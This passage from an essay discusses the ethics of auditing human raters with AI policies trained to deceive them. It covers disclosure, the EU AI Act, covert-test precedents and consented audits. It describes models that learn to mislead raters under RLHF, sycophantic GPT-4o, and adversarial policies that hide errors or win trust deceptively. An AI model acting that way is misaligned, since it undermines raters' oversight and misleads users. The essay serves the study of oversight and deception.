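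How much an audit adds to this danger depends on what is already available. Costello and colleagues found that the ordinary version of GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as a version without safeguards, so someone with bad intentions had little need for a special model. But the newer GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused the same task. As ordinary models become harder to misuse, a leaked adversary becomes more valuable. The danger also depends on the subject, since a policy that hides mistakes in school algebra is much less useful to a criminal than one that wins trust in conversation.

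The case for openness is that other people can find mistakes. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll could inspect Wen and colleagues' code and starting model, which is how they discovered that the reward model had never received the stories. If both had stayed secret, the result would still look like good evidence that standard RLHF produces models that mislead people. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing (2026)* went further and released its code, data and a demonstration of its simulated person, along with a discussion of misuse. A simulated person is itself a hazard because anyone can train a persuader against it.

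Software companies often keep a flaw secret until users can install a fix. That works less well here because a developer can fix its own rating process but not the public's habit of trusting a confident tone. Secrecy would also leave people unwarned. A sensible compromise is to publish the method, the counts and the kinds of error, and to let outside researchers test the adversary on the developer's own computers without taking a copy. The trained model and its most effective outputs should stay private.

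### The European ban on manipulative AI

Jaidka and Ahmed note that the EU's AI Act prohibits systems that use purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's behavior and impair their ability to make informed decisions. Under Article 5 of the Act as adopted in 2024, the ban, which has applied since February 2025, covers only distortion that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to cause it. A rater who approves a wrong program in a closed test has been misled but probably not harmed in that sense.

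Article 2 exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts testing before a system reaches the market, unless that testing takes place in real-world conditions. A university audit with volunteers therefore appears to be exempt, but a company that plants adversarial answers in its raters' daily work has a weaker claim to either exemption and would have to rely on the absence of significant harm. Data protection law applies separately. Swissinfo reported that a data protection official was concerned about the profiling of Reddit users, and records of which raters were fooled by which answers are sensitive too.

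### Covert tests of other inspectors

Airports routinely test baggage screeners by using software to project pictures of weapons onto X-ray images of real bags, then immediately telling the screener that the threat was fictional. Screeners know that these tests happen but not when, as with general consent. The immediate feedback also means that no screener leaves a shift still deceived by a test. However, the method tests only the threats in its picture library, a limit it shares with known-answer questions.

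Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails, and the evidence that this makes people more careful is poor. Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months in *Phishing in Organizations* (2022). Showing training material to people who fell for a fake email did not make them more resistant, and may have made them less so. A button for reporting suspicious emails did help, by letting the company detect real attacks quickly. This suggests that auditors of rating pipelines should put more effort into changing the process than into correcting the raters who were fooled.

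Staff resent tests that exploit something they care about. In December 2020, the web company GoDaddy tested employees with a fake email promising a $650 holiday bonus, and apologised after a public outcry. An adversarial policy rewarded only for deceiving raters could easily find the same kind of bait.

In the closest precedent for an audit of reviewers, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code to the volunteers who maintain Linux, a widely used operating system, to see whether they would accept it. Sen and colleagues report that the researchers neither told the maintainers nor obtained proper approval first. In response, the maintainers banned contributions from the university. They might have agreed to a test if a few senior maintainers had known about it and could have stopped the code from reaching users.

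### The cost of not testing

People can be deceived even if no one runs audits. If ordinary training has taught a model to exploit an error people commonly make, its users see the same misleading answers without a consent form, debriefing or compensation. ChatGPT's users had none of these protections when they used the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. An audit might show 200 paid volunteers a few false answers each and then correct those answers.

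This is a strong argument for audits with consent, but it doesn't justify covert ones. The Zurich researchers also defended their study by citing the importance of its subject, and the moderators replied that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on its members. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias call the Zurich study unethical but defend transparent experiments.

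The argument also assumes that somebody acts on the results. If a company finds that its raters approve dangerous answers and releases the model anyway, the raters took the risk without any benefit to users. Before recruiting anyone, auditors should get the company to state in writing which results would delay a release.
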